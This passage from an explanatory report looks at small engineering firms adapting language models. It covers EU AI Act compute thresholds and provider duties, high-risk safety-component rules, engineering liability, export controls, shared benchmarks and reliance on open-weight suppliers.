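| Mid-sized firm, 8 billion parameters | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.01% |
| EnergyGPT | up to 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% |
| SES AI, 70 billion parameters | about 2.4 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| ChipNeMo, 13 billion parameters | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.2% |
| Commission's threshold | | 33.3% |

Even ChipNeMo would have needed about 28 times as much training to reach the threshold. The mid-sized firm would have to train Llama 3.1 8B on 5 trillion tokens to reach it, since Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion. At 34 per cent utilisation, that would take about 198,000 H100-hours and cost $1.2 million at CoreWeave's list price.

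If a firm can neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original developer used, the Commission replaces the relative threshold with a fixed one. For most models this is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is easier to reach with a large model. Thomson Reuters further trained an existing model with 17 billion active parameters on 200 billion tokens. One pass over that text takes about 2 × 10²² operations, or 61 per cent of the fixed threshold. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a hundred times as high.

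A firm that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the full duties apply, including risk assessment and incident reporting. These duties can apply even if the firm keeps the model in-house, because the Commission also counts internal use that is essential to a product or service for others. When a firm fine-tunes a model through an API, the model's developer may count as the one modifying it, partly because the developer controls the weights.

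The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make a firm a provider. The Commission will use its guidelines when it enforces the Act, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. So far it has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

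### The high-risk rules for safety components

The AI Act also regulates systems according to what they do, regardless of how much training went into them. A firm that spends $500 on an adapter could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need to manage risks, document the system, arrange human oversight, run a quality management system and monitor the system in use.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and pressure equipment. For products, the rules cover an AI system that is either the product itself or a safety component, if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

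The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only assist users, optimise performance or automate work do not perform a safety function. A model that helps an engineer write a simulation script is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, but one that decides when to shut down a compressor probably is, if the compressor falls under one of the product laws.

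Some engineering uses lie between these two cases. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, detecting dangerous situations or a need for maintenance can be a safety function, but ordinary quality control is not. In the listed uses, a system that only points an operator to relevant data may be exempt, while one that makes a specific recommendation is not. If a firm advertises its model for every kind of engineering work without excluding high-risk uses, the model may also count as high-risk.

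Machinery now follows its own regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to it by 2 August 2028. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects that a manufacturer will, in principle, need one safety assessment instead of two. All small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act previously reserved for the very smallest.

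Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic because they delay the requirements for high-risk systems without fixing them. That criticism is fair for a firm that sells safety components, but the narrower definition matters more than the delay for a firm that only wants a design assistant, because the definition will probably keep the system out of the high-risk category.

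Firms preparing to comply still lack most of the technical standards they need. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

Updating a system can also create duties. A high-risk system already on the market before the rules apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a vendor that retrains its model every quarter will have to decide each time whether it has significantly changed the design.

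### Who answers for the engineer's work

Most adapted models will fall outside the high-risk rules, but the engineer who signs a design remains responsible for it. The American Society of Civil Engineers said in a 2024 policy statement that AI cannot be accountable or replace a licensed engineer's judgement.

The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considered a more specific case the same year. An engineer had used AI to draft a report and a set of plans, then checked the report thoroughly and the plans only superficially. The plans left out required safety features. The board did not object to the use of AI, but found that the engineer had failed to keep proper control of the plans and had breached confidentiality by entering a client's information into a public AI tool without permission.

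Running an adapted model in-house would have solved the confidentiality problem, but the engineer would still have had to check the plans. A small firm therefore needs enough qualified reviewers for the work its model produces. If the model drafts plans in a tenth of the time but a proper check takes as long as before, checking will limit how much the firm can safely deliver.

A firm that sells its adapted model also risks liability for defects. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was negligent. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can count as its manufacturer. A university group that releases free and open-source software outside any commercial activity is exempt.

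### Export controls on technical data

Some engineering data cannot legally leave a country without a licence. US and EU export rules cover technical information about weapons and about dual-use goods, which have civil and military uses. Sending a controlled drawing to a server abroad can count as an export. Under US rules, showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as one. A firm with such data may therefore be unable to use an ordinary API or rent GPUs in another country.

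Training a model in-house avoids the transfer but can make access inside the firm harder to control. A retrieval system can check each person's permissions before it fetches a document, but a trained model can't do this for information stored in its weights, and may reproduce controlled information for anyone who asks the right question. A firm whose engineers have different permissions should therefore keep controlled documents out of the shared model's training data.

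If retrieval is not good enough, the firm can train a separate adapter on the controlled material and give only authorised staff access. The firm should protect the adapter as carefully as the documents and include it in any export review. The adapter may be only tens of megabytes, so somebody could easily copy it to an unapproved machine.

### Has the barrier fallen or moved?

Cheap adapters arguably open the field to small organisations. A group with one consumer GPU can now adapt a model with 8 billion parameters, and a firm without a GPU can pay by the token. With open-weight models, neither has to pay for pretraining. EU law adds little paperwork for ordinary fine-tuning. A small specialist firm may have better data for its field than a much larger company, because its engineers have spent years on the same kind of pump or bridge bearing.

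But most of the cost lay outside the adapter. The final training run made up less than 0.5 per cent of the mid-sized firm's bill and about 1 per cent of Thomson Reuters', so making it free would hardly change the total. Consistent with this, Mistral charges for data preparation and for its scientists' time. VentureBeat notes that most organisations lack the expertise to design the training and prepare large amounts of data.

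The second argument is stronger for any system whose answers affect real designs. Cheap adapters have made it much easier to try an idea, publish a study or build a prototype, but they have done much less to help a small firm show that a model is reliable enough for paid work.

Engineers are already liable for calculations they make with commercial software, and small firms manage this with checking procedures and insurance. This is harder with a language model because an engineer cannot predict which answers will be wrong. A conventional program that has passed its tests usually gives the same result for the same input, whereas a model may solve one beam problem correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong. The firm therefore has to check more of the output, which makes liability expensive.

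### How small firms can take part

The most practical option for a firm acting alone is to use the model only for tasks that software can check. The model might write simulation scripts, convert old code or fill in parameters for a standard analysis, with software testing every result before an engineer sees it. The engineer would then have to confirm only the inputs and assumptions. The firm should not use the model to summarise failures or choose load cases, because software cannot check that work.

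Shared benchmarks can lower the cost of testing. Suppose 20 firms jointly write 3,000 questions with checked answers, at $75 per question. The set would cost $225,000, or $11,250 per firm. If software can mark the answers, every firm can repeat the test after each update at little cost. Telecoms companies already have shared tests of this kind.

A public benchmark becomes less useful if its questions end up in training data, as happened with the safety dataset that Alderete and colleagues checked. The group should therefore keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Each firm also needs a sample of its own engineers' requests, because a model that does well on average across the industry may still mishandle one firm's drawings and naming rules.

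Firms can also pool their data to train a common model. If ten firms shared the mid-sized firm's $275,000 bill, each would pay $27,500. Competitors are unlikely to share project archives, and the trained model might reveal one firm's data to another. They have less to lose by sharing examples for commercial software they all use. The vendor could lead such a project, since it has the manuals and can run the examples in the software. It could also use the software to turn a few expert examples into many, as OceanCoder's developers did.

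A pooled model still needs an organisation that answers for it. If a consortium puts a general-purpose model on the market, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though sometimes the provider may be the consortium itself. The members should agree in advance who fixes errors, who pays for updates and who tells users about a fault. Otherwise each member may assume that another has tested the model.

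### Dependence on a few suppliers of open weights

Most of the engineering models described earlier started from weights that Meta, Alibaba or Google released. None of these companies has to release another model, or keep the same licence if it does. A firm can keep running the weights it has downloaded, so the main risk comes when it wants to move to a newer model. If no suitable successor appears, the firm's model will stay the same while rented models improve.

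Licences can also transfer duties to the firm. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and a firm still builds the model into a system that it sells there, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. The one-third threshold does not exempt the firm, because the duty concerns the original model. The firm would struggle to document training that somebody else carried out. A defence contractor that has to avoid models from certain countries may have even fewer models to choose from.

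A model with a permissive licence may still come with little documentation. Developers of free and open-source models must publish a summary of the training data, but they may be exempt from giving technical documentation to firms that build on their models, unless the models pose systemic risk. A firm that needs to explain its model to a client or regulator should check what the developer has published before choosing a base model.

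More suppliers of open models may emerge. In March 2026, NVIDIA formed a coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and several other companies to develop open models, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA and Mistral are building the first one, which will be the basis for NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 family. Mistral also released its Small 4 model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. These projects reduce dependence on Meta, Alibaba and Google, but the companies behind them may also change their plans.

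A firm can prepare to switch suppliers by adapting a second base model from another supplier, since the extra training run is cheap. It could then run its automatic tests on both models to find out how much work a switch would take.
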